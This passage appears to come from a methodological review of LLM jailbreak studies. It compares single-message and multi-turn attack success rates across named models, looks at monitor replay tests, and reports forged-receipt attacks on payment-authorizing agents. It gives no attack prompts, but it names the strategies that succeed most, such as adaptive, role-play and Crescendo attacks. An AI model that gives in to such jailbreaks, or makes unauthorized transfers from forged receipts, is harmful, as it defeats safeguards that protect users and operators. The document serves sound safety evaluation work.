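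*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three recent models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks. Fixed tricks that disguise a request almost never worked. Most of the successful attacks improved their messages step by step, so a test that used only the fixed tricks would have missed most of the weaknesses.

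The study counted an apparent success only if at least four of five judge models agreed, which should remove many of the false successes that accumulate over repeated attempts. But it spread its hundreds of thousands of attempts across many requests. If every request went to all three models, even 900,000 attempts would come to fewer than 40 per request for each model.

A recorded attack can't adapt to a defence that the tester adds later. Alfano and colleagues replayed Gray Swan's adaptive attacks on Beam and checked how many their new monitor would have caught. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the monitor flagged it by the end of the response. The attackers had adapted to Beam without the monitor. With it running, they would have noticed that some approaches no longer worked and tried others, so 0.56% is probably too low for a live attacker.

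### Single messages against conversations

The most striking published gaps are between single messages and longer conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a paper from Cisco, reports tests of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single messages and about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt.

| Target | Single message | Multi-turn attack |
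|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

Conley and Chang emphasize the ninefold increase for GPT-5.4. On its blog, Cisco adds that multi-turn rates in its earlier test of eight open models were two to ten times as high as single-turn rates. Cisco concludes that no model in the newer test is safe against an attacker who keeps adapting.

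The multi-turn attacker, however, could send several messages, while the single-turn attacker sent one and got one reply. Conley and Chang don't say how many messages the multi-turn attacks used or compare them with the same number of separate single-turn attempts. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the ninefold increase comes from conversation and how much from having more chances. If every request were equally difficult, GPT-5.4's single-turn rate of 2.74% could rise to 13% with five independent attempts and 24% with ten. Requests usually vary in difficulty, so the real increase would be smaller. *MT-JailBench* controls for the number of chances by giving every attack the same message limit.

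Attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded 26 to 35 percentage points less often in the multi-turn test than in the single-message test. Extra turns alone shouldn't lower the success rate on the same requests, because an attacker with several messages can always begin with the best single message. The two tests must therefore have differed in some other way. Cisco deliberately included single messages known to work well, which may explain the result, but the requests, the attackers' skill or the labelling of successes could also have differed. Any of these differences may have affected the other models' results too, so the gap for GPT-5.4 doesn't isolate the effect of conversation.

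Conley and Chang report the share of attacks that succeed, which is 24.68% for GPT-5.4. The share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded would be closer to ASR@N, but it can't be calculated from this figure. They count 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation, so GPT-5.4's rate means about 115 successes among roughly 97 conversations. Those successes could all fall within a quarter of the conversations, or every conversation could contain at least one.

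Comparisons within one of Cisco's tests are more reliable because they don't compare single messages with conversations. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, halved its multi-turn rate with all other conditions unchanged. In the same test, models also differed widely when facing the same kind of attack.

The next table sets Cisco's tests beside others in this section.

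| Test | Limit | Rollback | Attacker adapts | Safeguards | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, single message | 1 message | No | No | None added | Cisco's success labels |
| Cisco, multi-turn | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | None added | Cisco's success labels |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, ordinary audit | 30 turns | No | Yes | None added | Average of two models |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, wider search | 235 turns | Yes | Yes | None added | Average of two models |
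| Dou and Yang | 7 turns, 3 retries each | Yes | Yes | None added | Five-point scale, 4 or 5 succeeds |

Cisco's labels came from an earlier stage of its testing, and Conley and Chang did not recheck them. They also say they measured the models alone. A company that adds content filters, or the monitoring across sessions that some providers use, could see much lower rates.

An average over many attacks can also hide that only one of them benefits from conversation. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that authorize payments, compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of six kinds of attack. It recorded 10 unauthorized transfers in about 36,600 single-turn tests and 130 in about 34,900 multi-turn tests, a nearly fourteenfold increase in the rate. But 112 of the 130 came from one kind of attack, which used forged receipts. The other five kinds together succeeded 9 times in single-turn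 tests and 18 times in multi-turn tests. Fixing the problem with forged receipts would therefore remove most of the apparent danger of longer conversations.

Cisco's results look less concentrated. Averaged over the 15 models, success rates for its five multi-turn strategies ranged from 20% for Crescendo to 30% for role-play, so no single strategy explains the high multi-turn rates. Cisco would need to break down its single-turn results by strategy too to show which strategies gain most from the extra turns.
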